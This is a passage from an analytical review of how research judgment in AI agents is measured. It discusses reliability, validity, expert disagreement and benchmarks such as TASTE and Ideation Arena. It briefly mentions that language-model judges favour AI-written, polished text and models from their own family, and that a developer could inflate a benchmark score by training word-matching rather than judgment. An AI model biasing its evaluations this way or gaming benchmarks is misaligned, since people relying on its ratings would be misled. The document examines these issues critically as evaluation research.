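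Real measures may be less reliable than these. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the expert ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the forced-choice test has a reliability of 0.4. The expected correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.36. If an evaluator observes this value among 19 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.70. Correcting both ends for unreliability gives a range from about −0.25 to above 1, so the result is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a perfect one. Weak agreement in such a study can't by itself support or refute the claim that the measures capture one trait.

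Adding models would help, but with these reliabilities an evaluator would need roughly 210 models for an 80 percent chance of telling a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4. Improving the measures is more practical. Averaging scores from four times as many raters and using six times as many test items would raise both reliabilities to 0.8, provided the new raters and items were as good as the old ones. If the true correlation were 0.8, the expected observed correlation would then rise to 0.64, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.85 for the same 19 models.

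Interpreting a weak correlation requires knowing how reliable the measures are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how language models describe themselves with how 151 people rated their behaviour. The human ratings of guardedness (how cautious a model is) had a reliability of 0.62, so a strong positive relationship with the models' own descriptions should have been visible, but the correlation was −0.14, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.16. For verbosity, the correlation was 0.40 even though the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for error in both measures raised it to 0.71. But the interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so the evidence for a strong relationship was weak.

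Marsh and coauthors extended the matrix to use latent correlations, which estimate how strongly traits would correlate without measurement error. This makes it easier to compare cells whose measures differ in reliability, but it doesn't make up for a small number of models.

### Agents, tasks and raters

The matrix shows whether methods agree, but agents may also rank differently from one task to another within a single method. To examine this, researchers can have several raters score every agent on every task, then divide the variance in the scores into components:

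score = overall mean + agent + task + rater + (agent × task) + remainder

The agent component reflects how much agents differ in average performance across all tasks. The task and rater components reflect how much tasks differ in difficulty and raters differ in strictness. Neither changes the ranking of agents if all agents face the same tasks and raters. The agent × task component is larger when different agents do well on different tasks. The remainder includes rating errors and other interactions.

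Two invented sets of results show why this matters:

| Component | Share of variance if judgment is mostly one ability | Share of variance if judgment is several abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40% | 15% |
| Task | 20% | 20% |
| Rater | 10% | 10% |
| Agent × task | 10% | 35% |
| Remainder | 20% | 20% |

If ratings had no error, the expected correlation between agents' scores on two tasks would be the agent share divided by the sum of the agent and agent × task shares. This is 40 / 50 = 0.8 in the first case and 15 / 50 = 0.3 in the second. In the second case, how well an agent chooses on one task is a weak predictor of how well it will choose on the next. Nanda's view of judgment as a fairly general skill predicts something like the first case, while Sourbut's view predicts something closer to the second when the tasks come from different fields.

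An average over many tasks can hide this difference. With 20 tasks and one rater, the average score in the second case has a reliability of 15 / (15 + 35/20 + 20/20), or about 0.85. A developer could truthfully report a reliable benchmark of research judgment even though the agents' skills barely carry over between tasks. The average would rank agents on that mix of tasks, but the ranking could change with a different mix.

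A large agent × task share of the variance doesn't always mean there are several abilities. If each agent attempts each task only once, a lucky run looks the same as skill at that task, so evaluators need repeated runs to separate them. An agent may also do well on a task because its training data included a similar project. The case for several abilities is stronger if agents' strengths extend across related tasks, for example if agents that choose well on one biology task also choose well on other biology tasks but have no advantage in language processing.

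### Causes and sums

The matrix suits a reflective construct, which is one that causes its indicators. For example, temperature determines the readings of both a mercury thermometer and an electronic one, so their readings rise and fall together. If research judgment is reflective, one skill, such as a good sense of which experiments will be informative, makes an agent better both at choosing projects and at knowing when to stop.

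A formative construct is a sum of its indicators. A decathlon score adds up the points from ten events, and it can be a fair way to award a medal even if good shot-putters are poor runners. Research judgment could be a sum like this. An evaluator might separately measure how well an agent chooses projects, designs experiments and decides when to stop, then add the scores because all three skills matter to a research team.

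Low correlations between the parts would count against a single underlying skill, but not against treating judgment as a sum of the parts. However, the choice of weights can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A scores 80 on choosing projects and 40 on stopping, while agent B scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, A averages 60 and B averages 57.5. If stopping counts twice as much as choosing projects, A averages 53.3 and B averages 60. A forecast that represents judgment as one number therefore depends on the weights, which may need to change with the kind of research.

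Even if judgment is defined as a sum of separate parts, different measures of the same part should agree. For example, if an expert rating and a log metric are both meant to measure stopping decisions, they should identify the same agents as stopping at the right time.

Under the stricter condition proposed in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish this, so the paper calls for validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores. For a forced-choice test, that would mean finding out whether agents pick an option because they have compared what each experiment could reveal or because it contains familiar words.

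An attribute that distinguishes agents may also not correspond to any single process inside them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that models of differences between people don't support causal conclusions about what happens within each person. The same caution seems right for agents. Even if a single dimension ranks 30 agents well, each agent may use separate processes for choosing projects and for deciding when to stop.

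The measurement theorist Michael Kane argues that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, and that they need evidence for every step from the score to the conclusion. Suppose a model agrees with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. An evaluator would need fairly modest evidence to conclude that the model would agree with them about other proposals of the same kind. To conclude that it would make good decisions in the middle of a project, the evaluator would also have to show that the researchers' preferences are sound and that skill at judging proposals carries over to running experiments.

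Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply similar reasoning to AI benchmarks. They argue that accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A benchmark can therefore support a narrow claim even if it fails to support a broad one.

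Kane's approach is more useful for deciding what to do with a particular score. A company choosing an agent to screen proposals may not need to know whether research judgment exists as a single attribute. But the claim that four measures capture one ability is about what causes the scores, so Borsboom's condition is more relevant to it.

### Complications with language models

These methods come from psychology, where researchers can usually recruit unrelated people. Language models come in families that share training data and methods, and sometimes an underlying model. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and scores within a family correlate 0.6 on both measures. An estimate of the correlation between the measures would then be only about as precise as one from ten unrelated models.

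One check is to drop each model family in turn and repeat the analysis. Contreras did this with 25 models from 17 developers. Most of the structure in the models' self-descriptions remained, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

The choice of models also affects how strongly measures correlate. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so a sample ranging from very small to very large models can make unrelated skills look like one ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that factors from standard analyses of benchmark scores can be little more than proxies for model size. If a sample contains only the strongest models, scores may vary so little that even good measures of the same trait barely correlate. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem in human samples.

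Methods can also look more independent than they are. A language model might rate an agent's decisions for an "expert" score and then label the steps in the same log for a process metric. If it favours confident explanations in both tasks, the two measures will agree for reasons unrelated to research judgment. Using a second language model may not remove the problem, because models can share biases.

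The study by Contreras provides tentative evidence of this. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people, even though the two sets of ratings correlated 0.59 with each other. No judge rated models from its own developer, and the gap remained after controls for length and formatting. But with only 25 models, the data couldn't rule out a single common factor behind all three measures.

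It is safest to have people supply at least one of the measures. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator should check how far the bold cells of the matrix exceed the plain cells, rather than how far they exceed zero. If two methods share a bias that affects scores for both traits, the bias raises the plain cells as well as the bold ones.

### Existing uses on language models

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the matrix to personas simulated by language models. They measured six personality traits by three methods. Acting as each persona, the models filled in a questionnaire, chose what to do in everyday situations, and wrote open answers that a language-model judge scored. The personas were 75 well-known people and fictional characters, plus 200 that the researchers built from chat conversations.

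For the well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues ran 360 tests across combinations of traits, pairs of methods, models and ways of describing the persona. Correlations between measures of the same trait were significantly above zero in 99 percent of tests. They exceeded correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79 percent of tests, and those between different traits measured by the same method in 71 percent. All three conditions held in 68 percent of tests, compared with 75 and 63 percent for the personas from the two collections of chats.

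The results varied greatly by trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. For creative imagination, correlations between different methods of measuring the trait exceeded correlations between different traits measured by the same method in only 18 percent of tests on the well-known personas. If Zhang and colleagues had reported only whether measures of the same trait correlated, nearly all the measures would have appeared to work. Research judgment is arguably more like creative imagination than respectfulness, because both are harder to see in a short answer.

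The same model produced the answers for all three methods, so the agreement may partly reflect the model's own style. For the well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores with votes from an online community. The situational choices correlated 0.80 on average with the questionnaire but only 0.57 with the votes. The votes were a rough measure, so the difference doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the shared model.

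*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix to organise nine existing metrics of language models' behaviour. Its three traits are how unstable a model's answers are, what position they take, and how wide a range of views they cover. The framework pairs each way of changing the prompt with one metric and one trait, rather than measuring every trait by every method, so it doesn't provide the comparisons that Campbell and Fiske relied on.

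Neither of these studies measures research judgment. A study that compares expert ratings of judgment with a project's final result fills only one bold cell of the matrix, and Campbell and Fiske noted that such isolated results were the most common evidence in their field. With little extra work, the same experts could also rate implementation skill from the same logs. If the two sets of ratings correlated almost perfectly, the judgment ratings would probably reflect a general impression of the agent.

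## Expert ratings of research proposals and papers

An expert's rating is good evidence of an agent's judgment only if other experts would rate the work similarly and the rating depends more on the choice of research direction than on the writing or the amount of detail. Evidence that experts often disagree long predates AI agents.

### Disagreement in peer review

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of papers, so two committees deciding at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 percent, and each rejected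 about half of the papers that the other accepted. In both years, agreement was roughly 0.3 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each of those decisions combined several reviews. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, looked at individual reviewers, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two papers from the same conference, one set of reviewers favoured the same paper as another set 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

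Reviewers probably find it harder to agree on proposals than on finished papers, because they have to guess what the proposed work would find.

### The TASTE experiment

The most detailed evidence on proposals comes from TASTE, a test that Baig and colleagues built from AI safety researchers' ratings. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, inferred questions that could have motivated those proposals and wrote new proposals in response. For each of 45 questions, an automated process generated 80 proposals and kept three, for a total of 135.

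Four of the ten researchers rated each proposal. They spent about six minutes on it alone, discussed it with a partner for about four minutes, and then revised their scores. They also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers who had rated the same proposals but discussed them in a different pair.

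| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Discussion on its own did not raise agreement. Across all ratings, agreement went from 53 to 49 percent, a difference well within the noise. It rose only among ratings that a researcher held with strong confidence, where it reached 68 percent. That figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 80 percent. Averaging two partners' solo scores for these ratings gave only 57 percent, which is some evidence that the conversations did more than cancel out random errors.

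Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23 percent, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 percent, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work together accounted for about a third. More careful or better-informed reading could resolve that third, but not disagreements about how a technique will perform in an experiment nobody has run.

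The proposals were also unusually hard to tell apart. The automated process had already discarded most of the weak ones, and 72 percent of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3 on the five-point scale. Experts might agree much more often about a set that included both excellent and terrible proposals.

Low agreement among raters can hide real differences between proposals. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared the model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones and preferred each about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the exercise could hardly have detected a difference if there was one.

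### What the filters remove

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The larger gap raised agreement from 68 to 83 percent for proposals answering the same question, though on only 18 comparisons, and from 64 to 79 percent for proposals answering different questions. A few proposals dominated the 166 remaining pairs, with one appearing in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate agreement at 77 percent.

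That estimate is fairly sensitive to how it is calculated. When Baig and colleagues chose at random which pairs the cap removed, agreement ranged from 70 to 82 percent. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. For the other pairs, Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people, who may use the five-point scale differently.

The confidence and gap filters kept only 166 pairs, about 1 percent of the possible comparisons if the ten researchers shared the work evenly. In that case, each rated about 54 proposals and could have compared about 1,400 pairs, or about 14,000 for the whole group.

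TASTE's filters drop pairs of proposals that experts are unsure about, which is practical because an answer key that other experts reject half the time is useless. Experts may be unsure because the two proposals are about equally good, and then the choice matters little. But they may also be unsure because one is much better in a way that is hard to see in ten minutes, and then choosing well matters a lot. A research group that has already thrown out its weak proposals mostly faces close choices, so a high score on TASTE would be better evidence that a model can screen out bad proposals than that it can find the best of several good ones.

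The alternative is to keep the close pairs and use more raters. If preferences follow a normal distribution, 53 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between two raters, and reaching a reliability of 0.7 would require averaging the ratings of more than 20 people. With 68 percent agreement, it would require two. Both rater counts are rough estimates, but the difference between them explains why the researchers chose to filter out the close pairs.

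Filtering also changed whose judgment the test represents. Of the ten researchers, one supplied 38 of the 92 labels, three together supplied 79, and four supplied none. Other researchers checked most of the labels, which helps, but a model could still lose points for disagreeing with one person's preferences.

### How models score on TASTE

Nineteen models read pairs of proposals, along with the researchers' scoring instructions, and predicted which proposal in each pair a particular researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent correct, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59 and xAI's Grok 4.5 with 58. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 percent. General capability predicted the ranking poorly, since Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 (56 percent) finished ahead of its much newer Opus 5 (51 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (48 percent). The newest model tested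 came out in July 2026, so later ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are not included.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 19 scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and chance alone would produce about 5.2 if every model had a true accuracy of 52 percent and made its mistakes independently. This comparison is rough, because models that make the same mistakes would differ less by chance, so more of the spread could be real. Even so, TASTE provides very little evidence about which models have better judgment. A ranking this unreliable would barely correlate even with a perfect measure of judgment, according to the attenuation formula.

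Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning effort in both formats. Its score rose from 48 percent with brief reasoning to 60 percent at the highest setting, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time.

Several details of the format also affected the scores:

- **Order:** Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.
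- **Wording:** Opus 5 scored 51 percent when it predicted a particular researcher's preference and 62 percent when it gave its own, which would put it ahead of Fable 5.
- **The question shown:** On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31 percent with the question visible and 47 percent without it. For five leading models, hiding it raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points on average.

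The last effect probably occurs because the models often chose proposals based on how well they answered the question, although the instructions told raters to ignore this. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, where this tendency matters less. A model's total score therefore depends on both its judgment of proposals and its ability to disregard a question it is shown.

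The models also weighed the proposals' qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers' labels correlated more with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' overall preferences mostly did not. So the models could often tell which proposal was more novel but gave novelty little weight. Whether that is bad judgment depends on whether the researchers were right to favour novelty.

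The researchers' 77 percent came after they had discussed the proposals, so it isn't a fair baseline for a model working alone. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and gap filters to ratings from before the discussion, agreement was 46 percent for proposals answering the same question and 59 percent for the rest. Fable 5 may be about as good as a researcher working alone at predicting what other researchers prefer, although these pairs are not identical to those in the final test.

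### One ability or one impression?

Even if experts agree, their ratings may reflect something other than judgment. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers compared proposals from 24 AI systems. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the papers that a published paper had cited, and proposed a new method based on them. The researchers saw two proposals at a time, without knowing which systems had written them, and picked a winner on each of overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. Chen and colleagues used more than 6,000 comparisons to give each system a rating on each quality, similar to a chess rating.

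The five sets of ratings correlated above 0.95 with one another. Chen and colleagues conclude that how well models come up with ideas depends on a general reasoning capability rather than separate skills. Their conclusion, if correct, would support treating at least this part of research judgment as one ability.

But a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every score, would produce the same pattern. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were implausibly similar. In Ideation Arena, the same researcher gave all five verdicts on a pair, so a researcher who liked a proposal could easily have favoured it on all five. It is suspicious that novelty and feasibility rise together so closely, since a more original idea is often harder to carry out.

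The choice of systems also raises the correlations. The systems range from agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to GPT-5.1, and the weakest often wrote vague or incomplete proposals that lose on every quality. The published ratings for novelty and feasibility correlate about 0.95 across all 24 systems, but about 0.83 among the top 12. Much of the near-perfect correlation therefore comes from including weak systems. This doesn't prove that novelty and feasibility are separate skills, because a narrower range lowers almost any correlation.

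Length is one possible source of a halo. When two systems had similar ratings, researchers preferred the longer proposal 56 percent of the time on overall quality, 53 percent on novelty and 59 percent on specificity. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the rankings correlated 0.75 to 0.88 with the originals, so length affects the rankings but doesn't explain most of them. The adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, because describing an experiment properly takes more words.

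*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a pure halo effect. Experts compared literature reviews by people and AI systems. Across systems, ratings of overall usefulness correlated 0.99 with ratings of structure and 0.96 with ratings of the suggested research directions. But pairs of experts agreed 86 percent of the time about which review was more useful and only 56 percent of the time about which suggested better research directions. If one impression had determined every score, they would have agreed almost as often on research directions as on usefulness.

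The sample was probably small, since all the agreement figures are multiples of 1/36 and may come from as few as 36 comparisons. The low agreement on research suggestions is still notable because that is the quality closest to research judgment.

Bao and colleagues also found that experts can separate qualities. They sent thousands of scientists hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. A model that Bao and colleagues trained only on the novelty ratings correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more feasible 41 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

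These scientists rated short hypotheses on topics they knew very well, whereas the researchers in Ideation Arena compared long proposals, in which polish and detail could make more of an impression. Bao and colleagues also compared hypotheses about the same paper, while Chen and colleagues compared averages for whole systems. Both results could be right, because a strong system may write proposals that are better in every respect than a weak system's, even though each system has to trade novelty against feasibility when it chooses between its own ideas. Research judgment is mostly about that choice, so the 0.95 correlations provide little evidence about it.

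A better experiment would have different researchers rate different qualities of the same proposal. One person's overall impression then could not make the scores correlate, so any remaining correlation would be much stronger evidence of a general ability.

### What experts prefer

Bao and colleagues also asked the scientists how willing they would be to pursue each hypothesis, which is close to asking for their research judgment. Each extra point for probability of being true was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, even when their other ratings were equal. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. All the scientists knew that AI had generated the hypotheses, which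 may have influenced some of them.

A scientist who is equipped for only some projects can sensibly prefer familiar ideas. An AI agent has different resources, so a scientist's willingness to pursue an idea is a poor standard for scoring the agent's judgment.

Experts in different fields may also want different things. The scientists in this survey cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true, while the safety researchers in TASTE tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel and less tractable. The instructions for TASTE encouraged this to some extent, since raters were told to focus on concepts and not to worry much about whether a project would fit the time available. An agent could therefore match one group's preferences and do badly with the other, even with the same judgment.

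### Language models as raters

Expert time is expensive, so many researchers use language models to rate ideas instead. The best evidence on a recent model comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas on six qualities, such as importance and soundness, and five language models scored the same ideas. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.43 for the weakest model.

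Liu and colleagues take this as support for using Astra as a judge. A correlation of 0.57 corresponds to agreeing on about 69 percent of pairs, which is well above the 53 percent for solo ratings in TASTE. One likely reason is that the 72 ideas came from six systems and 12 research areas, so they may have differed more in quality. Earlier studies give a mixed picture of how models compare with experts:

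| Study and quality rated | Experts with one another | Language models with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues, overall quality of proposals | 77% (filtered pairs) | 41–60% |
| Chen and colleagues, overall quality of proposals | 57% | 60–73% |
| Zhao and colleagues, research suggestions | 56% | 62% |
| Zhao and colleagues, overall usefulness of reviews | 86% | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues, average of six qualities | 0.57 (correlation) | 0.43–0.59 (correlation) |

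Chen and colleagues report agreement figures that are hard to reconcile. If two experts agree only 57 percent of the time, a judge that always gave the majority opinion would match a single expert in about 65 percent of cases, yet Gemini 3 Pro reached 73 percent. They also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61 between experts, which would normally go with a raw agreement much higher than 57 percent. The experts probably agreed more than 57 percent of the time.

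Researchers sometimes check a model's ratings by comparing them with another model's, but this can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other on 74 to 78 percent of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, while Qwen agreed with experts on only 55 to 62 percent. On research suggestions, the models agreed with each other 74 percent of the time and the experts 56 percent, so the models would seem to be the better judges if consistency were the only measure.

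The AI judges were consistent partly because they shared a preference for AI-written reviews that the experts did not have. The experts ranked human-written reviews first on every quality, and these reviews won 77 percent of their decisive matches against reviews by AI systems. Qwen ranked GPT-5.2's reviews first for overall usefulness and the human reviews eighth out of ten. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models favor fluent, polished writing in a style similar to their own.

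Bao and colleagues found a similar bias with scientific hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The models also rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists were often harsh. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality.

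These models are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models agreed more with experts in the InsightPro comparison. But Astra itself generated all 72 ideas in that comparison, so it could not have revealed a bias against human work.

Expert examples can correct some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen similar comparisons that experts had already judged, along with research gaps from human-written reviews. The correlation between its ranking of systems on research suggestions and the experts' ranking rose from 0.43 to 0.84. This makes the model a better substitute for those experts, but also passes on any biases they have.

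Liu and colleagues directly tested whether presentation affects a model's ratings by having an agent expand short descriptions of ideas into detailed plans without changing the core idea. For their multi-agent system, the average soundness score from two model judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while scores for importance fell slightly and scores for contribution barely changed. The agent could look up more literature as it wrote, so the plans may have contained better arguments as well as more detail. Still, the result suggests that soundness ratings depend more than importance ratings on how an idea is written up. An evaluator who wants to know how well an agent chooses directions should probably give more weight to importance.

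Scores from *InnoEval* (2026), an automated system for evaluating research ideas, seem less affected by a halo effect. Novelty correlated slightly negatively with feasibility, while significance correlated positively with every other quality. The paper presents this pattern as convergent evidence that the system captures what makes a good idea, because it matches how scholars think about research. The pattern is plausible, but a single evaluator produced all the scores, and convergent validity requires agreement between different ways of measuring.

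## Forced-choice tests scored by authors' choices, citations and hindsight

TASTE treats expert preference as the right answer. Other researchers have built similar tests that take the right answer from what a paper's authors planned to do next, what happened later in a project, or how often a paper was cited. If research judgment is one ability and all these answer keys reflect it, a model that does well on one test should do well on the others. This prediction should be fairly easy to meet, because most of the tests share a format, which on its own tends to make scores agree.

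### Authors' choices

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* tests whether models choose the next step that a paper's authors recommended. Trehan and Chopra showed each of eight models all 80 pairs of directions twice, once in each order, and counted a match only if the model picked the recommended direction both times. Random guessing would produce a match 25 percent of the time.

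| Model | Matched the authors | Chose the other option both times | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
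| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

The sample is too small to rank most of these models. Gemini 3 Pro (57 to 77) and Llama 4 Maverick (35 to 56) are the only two whose 95 percent intervals don't overlap. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 80 pairs come from only 19 papers.

A program that always picked the option most similar to the project would score 80 percent. Every model scores lower, even if an answer that changes with the order of the options counts as half right, which would give Gemini 3 Pro 76 percent. A developer could therefore raise a model's score well above the current best by teaching it to match words, without improving its judgment. A model also loses points for taking a project somewhere new, even when it has good reasons.

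The models don't seem to rely much on similarity. They firmly chose the direction the authors didn't take in 25 percent of cases where the authors' direction was closer to the project, and in 30 percent of cases where it was further away. Similarity therefore probably hasn't inflated current scores by much, but it makes a future rise hard to interpret. Test designers could fix this by choosing pairs so that the authors' direction is the closer one in only half of them.

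The models' disagreements with the authors clustered in certain pairs. At least four models firmly preferred the option the authors had not chosen in 24 of the 80 pairs, and no model did so in 35. If the models had disagreed with the authors independently, at the same average rate, the expected numbers would be about 11 and 7. Either the models share some preferences or the authors' direction was weaker in some pairs.

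People disagreed with the authors too. In a pilot with ten participants, 58 of 95 choices (61 percent) matched the authors', and on one pair all five people who answered chose the other direction. But most participants were not senior researchers. They had a median of three years' experience in machine learning, and six had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They also saw only 23 of the pairs, each in one order, so their score isn't comparable with the models' scores.

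Trehan and Chopra asked seven of the models to predict the authors' choice in cases where the models themselves had firmly chosen the other option. The models gave the same answer as before in 73 percent of cases and switched firmly to the authors' choice in only 7 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't come from models knowingly overruling the authors. However, Trehan and Chopra reran only the disagreements, so they couldn't tell whether the new wording would have turned some matches into mismatches.

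### Hindsight from a judge

In Anthropic's comparison, a Claude judge that knew how each session ended chose between the model's next step and the researcher's. The 129 detours came from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Unlike in the other tests, the models had to come up with a next step themselves, and only the judge made a forced choice.

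Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 reached 55 percent, Opus 4.7 59 percent, and Mythos Preview 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, the 95 percent interval for the 13-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview runs from about 1 to 25 points, though the estimate should be somewhat more precise because the models were compared on the same moments.

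Every moment in this comparison was one where the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. As a check on the judge, Anthropic repeated the comparison on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If detours made up a tenth of all research decisions, a model that won 64 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest would beat the researcher about 24 percent of the time overall. In the other 76 percent, it may often suggest the same step as the researcher rather than a worse one.

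The check rules out a judge that always favours AI suggestions, but not one that relies too much on the ending. A judge that tends to rate the human's step lower when the session went badly and higher when it went well would also produce a high figure on the first set and a low one on the second. This bias can't explain why newer models score higher than older ones, though, because the human's step and the ending are the same for every model.

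The shared model family could explain part of that rise, since the judge and all nine models in the comparison are Claude models. If newer Claude models reason and write more like the judge, their scores could rise without any improvement in judgment. Anthropic gives one approximate figure for all the models on the strong moves, so the check doesn't show whether newer models gained there too. A panel of judges from different model families would help. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has models from three families inspect the same later evidence about two proposals and takes the majority vote. This reduces the influence of any one family's biases, but not of biases that all three share.

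### Hindsight from recorded results

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the recorded results of agents' work as the answer key. They searched agents' logs for forks, points where an agent could have gone in either of two directions, and turned 502 of them into questions, 390 about software engineering and 112 about machine-learning research.

In one research question, an agent has to repair a language model with corrupted word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word). It can retrain the embeddings or rescale them. Retraining is the correct answer because one agent that tried it reduced the model's error from about 10.5 to 7.4, while another that tried rescaling reduced it only to 10.1.

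This is a "parallel" fork, which compares two attempts at the same task. The others are "detour" forks, in which a single agent tried one approach, saw it fail, and recovered with another. Parallel forks are valuable because agents tried both directions, which is rare in tests of research judgment. But with only one attempt at each, the worse direction can easily come out ahead by luck. Pan and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to reject forks where luck, a crash or careless execution explained the difference, which helps if the model can identify such forks. In a detour fork, the second approach also had an advantage, because the agent had learned from the first failure.

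The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.5 and Claude Opus 5 with 55.5. Guessing would score 25 percent, because an answer again had to be right in both orders. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the questions, and the engineering logs came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the research questions, where most of the logs came from Claude models, Opus 5 was narrowly ahead with 64.3 percent. These differences are small, but they would be expected if models find it easier to judge work by models from the same family.

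Four other models filtered the questions, removing any that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone and any that one of them answered differently from the key after reading the full record. Two human reviewers then checked a sample of 100 questions, including some rejected ones, and agreed with the key in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference. The reviewers had already seen how both directions turned out, so their agreement shows that the key matches the results, not that anyone could have known the better direction in advance.

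Three quarters of the questions may not require much judgment under uncertainty. A language model sorted them by how far ahead an observer would have to look to justify the right answer, and for 377 of the 502, the evidence was already in the log at the decision point. The average score was 62 percent on questions with a clearly visible decisive fact and 43 percent on those where the answer had to be inferred from several hints. On the 69 questions that only further work could settle, it was 21 percent, slightly below chance.

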